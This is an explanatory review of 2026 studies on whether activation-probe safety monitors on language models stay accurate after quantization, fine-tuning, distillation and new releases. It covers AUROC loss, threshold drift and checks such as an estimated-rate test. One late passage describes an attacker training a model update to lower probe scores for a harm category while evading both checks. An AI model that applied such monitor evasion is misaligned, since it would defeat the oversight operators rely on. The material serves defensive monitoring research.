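In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open-weight chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and tested them on updated versions of the same models. One probe was trained to detect harmful prompts, one to detect personal information, and one to detect high-stakes situations in synthetic text. Another, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, was trained to separate dangerous requests from safe ones that only sound dangerous. Its prompts came from XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts with contrasting examples such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?".

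Five of Duan's twelve updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, trained for general instruction following, for refusing harmful requests and for removing personal information. Three more merged the same adapters into the model by adding the correction BA permanently to W. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits. With six layers and five probes per layer, the design had 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed 2,520 because three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma.

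Duan fixed two criteria before the full run. A big drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update, whatever it was before.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all five forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the form | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
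| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization accounts for only 16 of the 768 big drops. Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantization to preserve a model's outputs, which mostly preserves its activations too, while fine-tuning can change them freely. LoRA and merged LoRA failed in almost exactly the same cells, so the drops come from the changed weights, not from how the software applies them. The choice of cutoff matters little, since at any value between 0.03 and 0.07, big drops stay below 7% for quantization and above 35% for the adapters.

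These percentages are less reliable than the 2,520 cells would suggest, because all the fine-tuning results come from eight adapters, four per model. The finding that QLoRA is worse than LoRA is also doubtful, because Duan trained the QLoRA adapter only for safety and compared it with an average over three kinds of LoRA adapter.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with XSTest on the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. They confirmed that refusal adapters damage probes more than quantization does. Adapters trained on only 256 or 512 examples lowered the AUROC of ordinary frozen probes by 0.05 to 0.10, and QLoRA did about as much damage as LoRA. Quantization lowered AUROC by less than 0.005 on the 7B model, but on the 3B model it lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04, mostly at one layer.

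### Some monitors are more fragile than others

Duan's four monitors went through the same updates with very different results:

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
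| Refusal-compliance (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates combine quantization and fine-tuning. Since quantization caused so few big drops, fine-tuning alone must have caused a big drop in at least 82% of the cells for personal information and at most 12% of those for refusal-compliance.

Part of this spread comes from the AUROC scale, which is compressed near 1. A measure without that compression is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of the two classes in units of the spread within each class. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread,

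AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applied to the medians in the table, this gives a loss of about 0.46 for personal information, 0.36 for high-stakes situations, 0.29 for refusal-compliance and 0.27 for harmful prompts. Personal information is still the most fragile, but the refusal monitor lost about as much separation as the monitor for harmful prompts. It simply had more to spare, since its d′ started at about 3.5.

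AUROC also understates the loss in performance at the low false-positive rates where an operator would use a monitor. For monitors of high-stakes situations, a median AUROC loss of 0.014 accompanied a median loss of 12 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. These recall figures are noisy because Duan's test sets had at most about 150 negative prompts, so a 1% rate corresponds to only one or two false positives.

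Duan suggests that probes for personal information are fragile because the model may encode such a narrow detail of the text along directions where activations vary little, which fine-tuning can easily displace. Another reason may be that two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the model handles personal information. But the refusal probes held up fairly well even after training on refusals, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always damage its monitor.

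### The information usually survives

A frozen probe can fail because the update erased the property from the activations, or because the model now encodes it differently. To tell these apart, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. For example, if a frozen probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.85 to 0.70, a new probe with the median recovery would reach about 0.847.

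That is strong evidence for representational drift, a milder version of the swapped coordinates in the medical comparison. Drift also explains why Duan could repair stale probes by mapping the new activations back to the old coordinates. Duan could predict many of the failures from measurements on the old model.

Even when recovery is high, the refit probe may use a different signal from the old one. Where prompts contain personal information, it is explicit in the text, so a new probe could learn to detect it from other traces of that text. This may not matter to an operator who only wants a working detector again, but it matters more for deception, where a probe that relies on a substitute signal can fail on the next set of cases.

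### Why rotation need not break a probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested much heavier updates and found almost no loss. The study used four base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Each had two successors, its developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on about 800,000 samples from its larger model R1. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model with XSTest and applied it unchanged to both successors. Each test used kinds of prompt that the probe had not seen in training.

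Tsatsos also measured how far each update rotated the safety direction, which runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUROC on the base | Distilled: change in AUROC | Distilled: rotation | Chat: change in AUROC | Chat: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
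| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The angle by which the safety direction turned did not predict the change in AUROC. Directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, turned by similar amounts under distillation. The estimates are rough because they are based on only 450 prompts, and the error range for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes an AUROC loss of about 0.045.

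A probe can still separate safe from unsafe prompts after the safety direction rotates, because its score, w·z + b, depends only on how far the activation z extends along the weight vector w. Suppose w = (1, 0, 0), and the average unsafe prompt differs from the average safe one by (1, 1, 0), so their scores differ by 1. If an update changes the difference to (1, 0, 1), the safety direction has rotated by 60 degrees, but the gap in scores is still 1 because the change is perpendicular to w. As long as the spread of scores within each class also stays the same, the probe separates the classes as well as before. A change to (0, 1, 1) would also be a 60-degree rotation, but it would reduce the gap between the average scores to 0.

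Even a moderate rotation directly away from w lowers a probe's score only slightly. If the safety direction starts parallel to w and turns by an angle θ, the gap shrinks to cos θ of its original size, which is 87% at 30 degrees. By the formula for d′, a probe that would otherwise score 0.90 then scores 0.87. At 35 degrees it scores 0.85, a loss slightly smaller than Duan's big drop.

On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a refit probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angle alone. This suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to w, but the pattern comes from four models and did not appear in the chat versions.

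Cases were also slightly easier to separate in the successors than in their base models, which offset some of the loss. On the distilled Llama model, the frozen probe scored 0.897, about 0.01 below the old figure of 0.908, while a refit probe scored 0.930. An owner who compared the frozen probe only with the old figure would miss the 0.03 gain from refitting.

### What the stable probes were reading

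A probe might also keep its AUROC after an update because it mostly detects alarming words in the prompt, which the update doesn't change. Tsatsos tested this with classifiers that used only the text. The best one, which used short runs of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest. The probes reached 0.88 to 0.93, so they were detecting much more than vocabulary.

The base probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a separate collection from which Tsatsos took 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, against 0.64 for the classifier. For Llama, the difference was only 0.03, which is within the margin of error. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts.

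The frozen probes' AUROC on OR-Bench still changed little between the base models and their successors (−0.015 to +0.053). But stability is less useful if a probe was already poor, and only the 32B model's probe would have met Duan's entry requirement of a 0.75 AUROC before the update.

### Why the results disagree

Duan and Tsatsos disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because Tsatsos trained only on XSTest, the source of Duan's most stable monitor. The choice of dataset can't fully explain the difference, since Bakker and Louizos found clear losses on XSTest too. It also doesn't fit the results for harmful prompts. On those prompts, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found no AUROC change larger than 0.0058 in 18 comparisons, many of which used WildGuardMix, the collection from which Duan drew the harmful prompts.

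The three studies built their probes differently:

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Final token of the prompt, in chat format | Average of the last 8 tokens, raw text | Average over the whole prompt or the user's message |
| Layer | Six fixed layers, all counted | Best layer on the old model | Best layer on the old model |
| Regularisation | Not stated | Weak (C = 1) | Strong (C = 0.001 or 0.003) |
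| Training prompts per probe | At most 595 | 375 to 400 | 3,200 |
| Updates | Quantization, small adapters | Distillation, full post-training | New releases, post-training, small adapters |

Duan's figures include results from layers that an operator would probably never choose. But Shire and Kim also tested every second layer in part of their study, and only two of those 156 results met either of Duan's criteria. The largest fall was 0.106. Choosing the layer well evidently helps, but a poor choice is unlikely to explain big drops in 43% of cells.

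Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Strong regularisation and more training data both make a probe less dependent on chance patterns in its training set, so they should help it keep working after an update. Weakening the penalty to C = 1 raised Shire and Kim's largest fall from 0.106 to 0.157. But Tsatsos's probes used the weaker penalty, were trained on fewer prompts than most of Duan's monitors, and still separated cases after the update, so neither factor can be decisive by itself.

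The type of update would, if anything, predict the opposite result, because one would expect distillation on 800,000 samples to disturb a model more than a small adapter does. Shire and Kim also trained nine LoRA adapters of the same rank as Duan's, on a different model, and none met Duan's criteria on the average of five probes.

Very short training may be part of the explanation. In all three of Shire and Kim's training sets, the average benign activation had moved further after 25 steps than after 400. If Duan's adapters were trained as briefly, they may have moved the activations more than a long training run would have.

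That leaves the token position. The final token of a chat-formatted prompt usually belongs to the template and marks where the answer begins. The model predicts the first word of its answer at that position, and post-training largely trains the model how to answer. The user's tokens come earlier, and the model processes each one without access to later tokens.

### The answer position changes more than the text

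*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured this difference between positions in six base models and their post-trained versions. The task, which was unrelated to safety, was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock trained probes on one version of each model and tested them on the other, in both directions. Averaged across models, probes on the tokens of the text lost at most 0.15 d′ at any depth. Probes on the last position of the prompt lost 0.7 to 1.9 d′ in the upper third of the network. For comparison, a fall in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76.

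The result for the text positions is weaker than it looks. On two of the three sets of texts, most of those probes separated the classes perfectly or almost perfectly, so a loss would be hard to detect. The set of short chat messages was harder, and the largest loss for any model on that set was 0.16 d′. Laubrock also standardised each model's activations separately, so a completely frozen probe might have lost more.

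Post-training seems to have permanently removed some information at the last position. In four of the six model families, even newly trained probes scored 0.4 to 0.9 d′ lower on at least one set of texts after post-training. This is less encouraging than Duan's recovery of 0.981, and it suggests that drift and partial erasure can occur together.

An experiment on the models' own answers supports the distinction between positions. Fine-tuning one model, Apertus, had lowered the d′ of its answers about textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. Laubrock then copied layer 16 activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying activations at the positions after the text restored the d′ to 0.41, while copying those at the text positions left it at −0.11. In the lower layers of Apertus, though, the text positions carried part of the change.

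The position a probe reads could therefore explain why Duan's probes, which read the final token, failed more often than probes that averaged over the user's text. One of Duan's checks is consistent with this. In 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the response and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

This explanation is untested, and some facts don't fit it well. Duan's refusal monitor also read the final token but rarely had a big drop. QLoRA did the most damage around the middle layers, whereas Laubrock found the largest losses near the top layers. Laubrock also compared base models with fully post-trained ones, while Duan added small adapters to models that were already post-trained. A direct test would run Duan's probes on the same adapters twice, once on the final token and once on an average over the user's message.

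If the explanation is right, an operator who monitors requests could gain some stability by averaging over the user's message. This wouldn't work for a monitor that detects lies or hallucinations, because it has to read the answer.

### Verdicts that change while the averages hold still

Even the mildest changes, which leave the model's weights alone, can alter a monitor's verdicts. Rounding often depends on the batch size, the number of texts that the hardware processes together, so the same text may produce slightly different activations when the server is busier.

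Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect the verdicts of 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri used batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, with one 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats, and compared each probe's verdicts text by text for each pair of settings.

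| Token the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Changed verdicts where the tokens matched | Changed verdicts where the tokens differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.04 | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.18 | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.23 | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.31 | 0.15% | 12.87% |

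The share of verdicts that changed was two to nine times the change in accuracy. At the 20th generated token, about 28 verdicts per 1,000 changed, but accuracy moved by only about 3 per 1,000 because new correct verdicts offset most of the new errors. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0005. 6,671 verdicts switched one way and 6,813 the other.

Rounding rarely changed a verdict on identical text, but it sometimes changed the model's choice of word, so the probe then evaluated a different answer. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size made the two runs' outputs diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases. In the 32-bit format, it changed no tokens and none of 201,960 verdicts.

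About one changed verdict in 1,300 is probably tolerable for a monitor that reads only the prompt. A monitor that reads answers needs its individual verdicts checked under the live service's settings. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive than these probes because they run at low false-positive rates on harder cases, and production batches may be far larger than 16.

One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed outright. The model's activations were too large for the smaller range of this 16-bit format, and every value from the middle layers upward came out as "not a number". A probe at those layers would have had no usable input.

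## Why can a monitor rank cases well and still raise the wrong number of alarms?

An update that shifts or stretches all the monitor's scores in the same way does not affect AUROC, but it changes how many scores reach the alarm threshold. An operator who checks only AUROC would see nothing wrong, even if the monitor now flags six times as many harmless texts as before or misses most of the harmful ones.

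Suppose a probe's benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its harmful scores follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of T = 2.326 flags 1% of benign texts and 75% of harmful ones, and AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983. An update then turns every score s into 0.5 + 1.2s, which preserves the order of the scores and therefore AUROC. The benign scores now have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2, so T lies (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above their mean, and 6.4% of them exceed it. If the update instead turns s into −0.5 + 0.8s, AUROC is again unchanged, but T lies 3.53 standard deviations above the benign mean, and almost no benign texts and only a minority of harmful ones reach it.

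| | Before the update | s becomes 0.5 + 1.2s | s becomes −0.5 + 0.8s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 6.4% | 0.02% |
| True-positive rate | 75% | 93% | 30% |
| False alarms per million conversations | 10,000 | 64,000 | 200 |
| Harmful conversations caught, out of 100 | 75 | 93 | 30 |

The middle column shows a monitor that fails closed, and the right-hand column shows one that fails open. Reviewers would soon notice 64,000 false alarms a day. They might welcome a fall to 200, even though the monitor now misses 70 of every 100 harmful conversations instead of 25.

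Strict thresholds are the most sensitive to such shifts because they lie far out in the tail of the benign scores. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, a 5% false-positive rate rises 2.5-fold to 12.6%, while a 1% rate rises 3.4-fold and a 0.1% rate rises 4.8-fold.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared two kinds of damage to artificial scores. Adding a constant to every score left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, close to guessing. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC by up to 0.13. A new threshold repairs most of the damage from the added constant but little of the damage from the weaker signal. Because the scores are artificial, they show what AUROC can miss but not how often real updates cause either problem.

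### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim measured this on 16 pairs of public model versions, each with at most 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they trained probes for harmful prompts on the older version, set the threshold T to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the same probes and thresholds to the newer version. They tested two of the pairs on two collections of prompts and the other 14 on one, for a total of 18 cells.

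A 1% threshold is uncertain. With 1,000 benign prompts, it lies near the tenth-highest score, so a different sample would give a different T. Shire and Kim therefore trained five probes per cell and split the benign prompts 1,000 times, using one part to set T and the other to measure the false-positive rate. They called a cell "fail closed" if the rate at least doubled on average, and "fail open" if it fell by half or more.

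The first phase of the study covered six updates from a base model to its chat version and one from an older base model to a newer one. The second phase covered four new releases of chat models and five single post-training steps. In the table, SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and DPO is direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

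| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | True-positive rate | Change in AUROC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First phase** | | | | |
| Mistral-7B, base to chat (Aegis 2.0 prompts) | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | −0.006 | Closed |
| Mistral-7B, base to chat (WildGuardMix prompts) | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | −0.004 | Closed |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | +0.001 | Closed |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat (Aegis 2.0) | 2.4 | 42% → 54% | +0.005 | Closed |
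| Llama-3-8B, base to chat (WildGuardMix) | 2.1 | 70% → 80% | +0.005 | Closed |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | 2.2 | 41% → 54% | +0.004 | Closed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | +0.004 | Within limits |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to chat | 3.1 | 38% → 57% | +0.004 | Closed |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.000 | Closed |
| **Second phase** | | | | |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | −0.004 | Open |
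| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | −0.001 | Closed |
| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | −0.004 | Within limits |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | −0.001 | Within limits |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | +0.003 | Closed |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 | Within limits |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 | Within limits |
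| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | 0.8 | 83% → 78% | −0.001 | Within limits |
| Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.000 | Within limits |

The threshold failed closed in eight of the nine cells in the first phase. In the second phase, it failed closed in two cells and open in one. Duan's AUROC criteria flagged none of the 18 cells, because no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

The frozen monitor's false positive rate rose most on the chat version of Mistral-7B, from 1.01% to 15.12% on the Aegis 2.0 prompts. The table gives this as a 17.4-fold rise because it averages the ratio over the 1,000 divisions. The monitor also caught twice as many harmful prompts as before. Detection rose in all ten cells that failed closed, as it would if someone had lowered the threshold.

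The fail-open case was more dangerous. When Mistral-7B's chat version went from v0.1 to v0.2, the monitor's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. One such case among 18 is too few to estimate how common the problem is.

Four of the ten fail-closed cells are borderline. Each one's range of ratios across the 1,000 divisions included 2, so a different sample of prompts could have put it within limits. The large failures are clearer, and neither hardware nor the linear form of the probe explains them. Running one model on two types of graphics processor changed its false-positive rate by less than 0.3% of its value. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe still failed closed in seven of the nine first-phase cells.

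Other monitors show the same pattern. The base-model probes that Tsatsos tested kept their AUROC on distilled versions of the models, but the share of harmless, alarming-sounding prompts they flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68%. These probes used a default threshold, not one set for a target rate. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for a small language model, rather than a probe, that decides whether to approve an agent's commands. After quantization, the share of dangerous commands it approved rose from about 41% to 89%. Its AUROC fell from 0.895 to 0.830, which Duan's criteria would have flagged, but a fall of that size is little indication that the model now approves nearly everything.

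### What the two phases can and cannot show

Shire and Kim found failures in eight of nine cells when a base model was turned into a chat model, and in three of nine when a chat model was updated. Their design can't show that updating a chat model is much safer, because the two phases also differed in other ways. In the first phase, they fed every model raw text and averaged the activations over all of it. In the second, they put prompts for chat models into each model's own chat format and averaged the activations over only the user's message. Most of the first phase used Aegis 2.0, while all of the second used WildGuardMix. A rule fixed in advance determined which updates entered the second phase, but no record of such a rule survives for the first.

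The choice of which tokens a probe reads may be enough to change the result. When the second-phase probes read only the last position of the prompt, none of the nine updates failed closed and three failed open. Moving from Llama-3 chat to Llama-3.1 chat halved false positives in this test, whereas it more than doubled them in the main test. This test also used a newly selected layer and regularisation, so token position may not explain the whole difference. Still, Laubrock also found that post-training reorganises the last position much more than the text before it.

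Shire and Kim summarise two anonymous conference submissions from October 2026 that used OLMo-3, an open model with public checkpoints from several stages of training. *The Base Case* set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate and kept them fixed across versions of OLMo-3-7B and another model, Apertus-8B. The monitors still ranked cases well, but their false-positive rates drifted from 5%. They drifted less when the starting model was already post-trained. *Fighting the Drift* compared frozen and refit probes through the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and found that most of the gap between the frozen and refit probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage.

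*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference between a base model and its post-trained versions when probing for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The probe directions for the three post-trained stages of Olmo were nearly identical, with cosines of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. The cosine between the base model's direction and the later ones was only 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model. An old threshold can fail even when the direction stays the same, because an update can add a constant to every score.

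The threshold can drift even when the model represents the property more clearly than before. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained truth probes on successive versions of OLMo-3 and found that the probes made fewer errors after post-training, however many labels they were trained on. Refitting Shire and Kim's probes on the updated models left AUROC nearly the same or slightly higher.

These results suggest that the first step away from a base model changes a threshold's false-positive rate most, and that later steps in the same post-training run change it little. In Shire and Kim's table, the step from OLMo-2's base model to SFT multiplied the rate by 5.9, although the prompt format also changed at that step. The four later steps changed it by at most about a fifth. New releases of chat models are less predictable, since two of the four failed. An operator who is told only that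 an update is "chat model to chat model" can't tell whether it is a later step in the same run or a new release.

### Safety training moved the threshold more

A controlled experiment by Shire and Kim separates training content from most of these other differences. They trained LoRA adapters for one model, Mistral-7B, on three datasets for 25, 100 and 400 steps each. Alpaca contains general instructions, while HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF are safety datasets. The HH-harmless training data included some of the test prompts, so PKU-SafeRLHF gives the cleaner comparison.

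After 25 training steps, the average layer's false-positive rate was off target by a factor of about 1.6 with the Alpaca adapter and about 10 with the PKU-SafeRLHF adapter. At the worst layer, the PKU-SafeRLHF adapter made the rate 21 times its target. On a logarithmic scale, this adapter's average error was 5.5 to 5.8 times Alpaca's at all three training lengths. Each adapter comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

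The reason lies in how far the average benign prompt moves along the probe's weight vector w. If an update moves the average standardised activation by a vector d, the average score changes by

w·d = |w| × |d| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. After 25 steps at layer 12, |d| was 28.9 for Alpaca and 51.2 for PKU-SafeRLHF, and cos θ was −0.0013 and +0.0408. The movement along w was therefore about −0.04 for Alpaca and +2.1 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Both updates moved the activations almost perpendicular to w, yet the small remainder under safety training was enough to carry many benign prompts over the threshold.

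Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, but they have not shown that this is the cause. If it holds for other models, fine-tuning a model to be safer will tend to disturb its misuse monitor more than fine-tuning it for general use. Keeping the training run short does not prevent the errors, which were largest after 25 steps with all three datasets.

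### Two numbers account for most of the change

The worked example changed only the mean and the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim tested whether real updates behave the same way. Let μ0 and σ0 be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ1 and σ1 the same quantities afterwards. Their two-moment model replaces each old benign score s with

s̃ = μ1 + (s − μ0) × σ1/σ0

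and counts how many of the new values reach T. This resembles the intercept and slope of clinical recalibration, except that it uses only benign cases and compares two sets of scores instead of scores with outcomes. It also keeps the shape of the old distribution and does not assume that the scores are normal.

Before seeing any second-phase test scores, Shire and Kim registered a prediction that the model would come within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in at least 80% of cells. It did so in 90.5% of the 63 cells, which covered seven layer settings for each of the nine updates. Many of those cells were easy to predict because they had hardly changed. Among the 22 cells whose false-positive rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was accurate in 17, or 77%.

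Estimates based on the change in the mean alone were accurate in only 9 of those 22 cells. In the worked example, adding 0.5 to every score raises the false-positive rate from 1% to only 3.4%. The rate reaches 6.4% when the spread also widens.

The model explains a change only after the fact, because μ1 and σ1 come from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces, so a lab cannot use it to predict what an update will do. It does suggest that most of these failures are simple shifts and stretches of the scores, which a lab can look for without labelling new data.

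### Estimating the new alarm rate without new labels

The estimated-rate check turns this finding into a test. After an update, the operator runs stored benign prompts through the new model, applies the frozen probe, and calculates

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ1)/σ1)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ0)/σ0)].

The numerator estimates the new false-positive rate and the denominator the old one, both assuming that benign scores are normally distributed. The check flags an update if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For the two updates in the worked example, G is 6.4 and 0.02, so the check would flag both.

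The operator needs the stored prompts, their old scores, and access to the new model's activations at the probe's layer. The prompts must already be known to be benign, but no new labeling is needed. They should resemble the traffic for which the operator set T, because scores differ between prompt collections even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same base models those thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

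Shire and Kim compared the check with its alternatives on 156 combinations of model, dataset and layer from the first phase. About 103 of these were damaged, meaning the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule built from Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting alarms on the stored benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
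| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | More than 89.8% |

The AUROC rule missed almost everything, although it needs labelled harmful prompts as well as benign ones.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. It detected nearly all the damage but also flagged almost half of the harmless changes. A gap anywhere in the distribution can trigger it, including among low scores far from the threshold. It is also very sensitive in large samples. With 1,000 normally distributed scores on each side and the usual 5% significance level, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations is enough to trigger it, though such a shift raises a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%.

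Average thresholded confidence was designed to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data by counting the cases that exceed a confidence cutoff learned beforehand. Here it missed more than half of the damaged cases, even though it ranked damaged above undamaged cases slightly better than the estimated-rate check did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952). Its limit for raising a flag was evidently poor, which is the same fault found in the monitors it was checking. A better limit might make it competitive.

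Representation similarity ignores the probe altogether. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y hold the activations of the two models, one row per prompt, with each column's mean subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Subtracting the means removes any constant that the update has added to all activations, so CKA stays at exactly 1 under the kind of shift that can push benign scores over a threshold. Between the base versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, CKA never fell below 0.993 at any layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled. Its lowest value for the worst Mistral update was 0.918, which also sounds reassuring.

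Cosines between probe directions are also hard to interpret because each estimated direction depends on the prompts used. Varshney calculated the cosine between two estimates of the same direction in one unchanged model, each from a different half of the prompts. For harmful and harmless prompts on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was only 0.978 to 0.994, depending on the layer. A reported cosine of 0.99 therefore means little unless the author also says how many prompts were used.

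### Where the check fails

Counting alarms on the stored prompts works about as well as the formula with 1,000 prompts. With 200 prompts, a 1% rate amounts to two alarms, so one more or one fewer changes the measured rate by half. The formula uses all 200 scores, and Shire and Kim found that it separated damaged from undamaged cases better than counting did at that size. On the layers they had selected for the probes, the formula flagged 86% of the damage, somewhat less than its average over all layers.

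The check was less reliable when Shire and Kim shifted the scores artificially. It still flagged 95% of damaged cases but cleared only 57% of undamaged ones, and most of the false alarms came from downward shifts. Only one of the 18 real cells failed open, meaning that the monitor missed more harm, so there is little evidence from real cells that the check catches this kind of failure.

A stable average false-positive rate can also hide an increase on borderline prompts. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts rose 1.2-fold, well within the limits. But the frozen probe raised 2.2 times as many false flags as before on XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous. An operator who stores only typical benign traffic would miss this larger increase.

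The check also uses no harmful prompts, so it cannot detect an update that lowers only their scores. To test this weakness, Shire and Kim acted as an attacker who controls the update, training the model to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten percentage points without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. Testing the probe on labelled harmful prompts from the targeted category exposed all three attacks, but the researchers designed that test after seeing the attack's results and did not try it against an attacker who knew about it.

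## Can a monitor be moved to a larger model or another architecture?

An ordinary probe can't be moved to a model of a different size or family, because its weights apply to one model's coordinates. Researchers have tried three ways around this: describing texts by features that different models share, translating one model's activations into another's coordinates, and leaving the monitor on a fixed model that reads the new model's output. All three have worked in some tests, but most of those tests measured ranking, so they show little about whether an old threshold would still be right.

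### Why matching dimensions are not enough

A probe can be useless on a new model even if the model has the same width and depth as the old one. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and applied each model's probes unchanged to the other. On trivia questions, the transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.97 for probes tested on their own model. For unsafe answers, the transferred probes averaged 0.50. Individual results fell well above and below these averages. One transferred probe meant to identify correct answers had an AUROC of 0.20, so it ranked an incorrect answer above a correct one about four times in five.

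Hallucination detectors fail in the same way. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang et al., 2026) trained a small neural network on one model's activations and tested it on another's. Across five pairs of models, AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52. The paper also tested four existing kinds of trained detector on model families not used in their training, and each averaged about 0.5.

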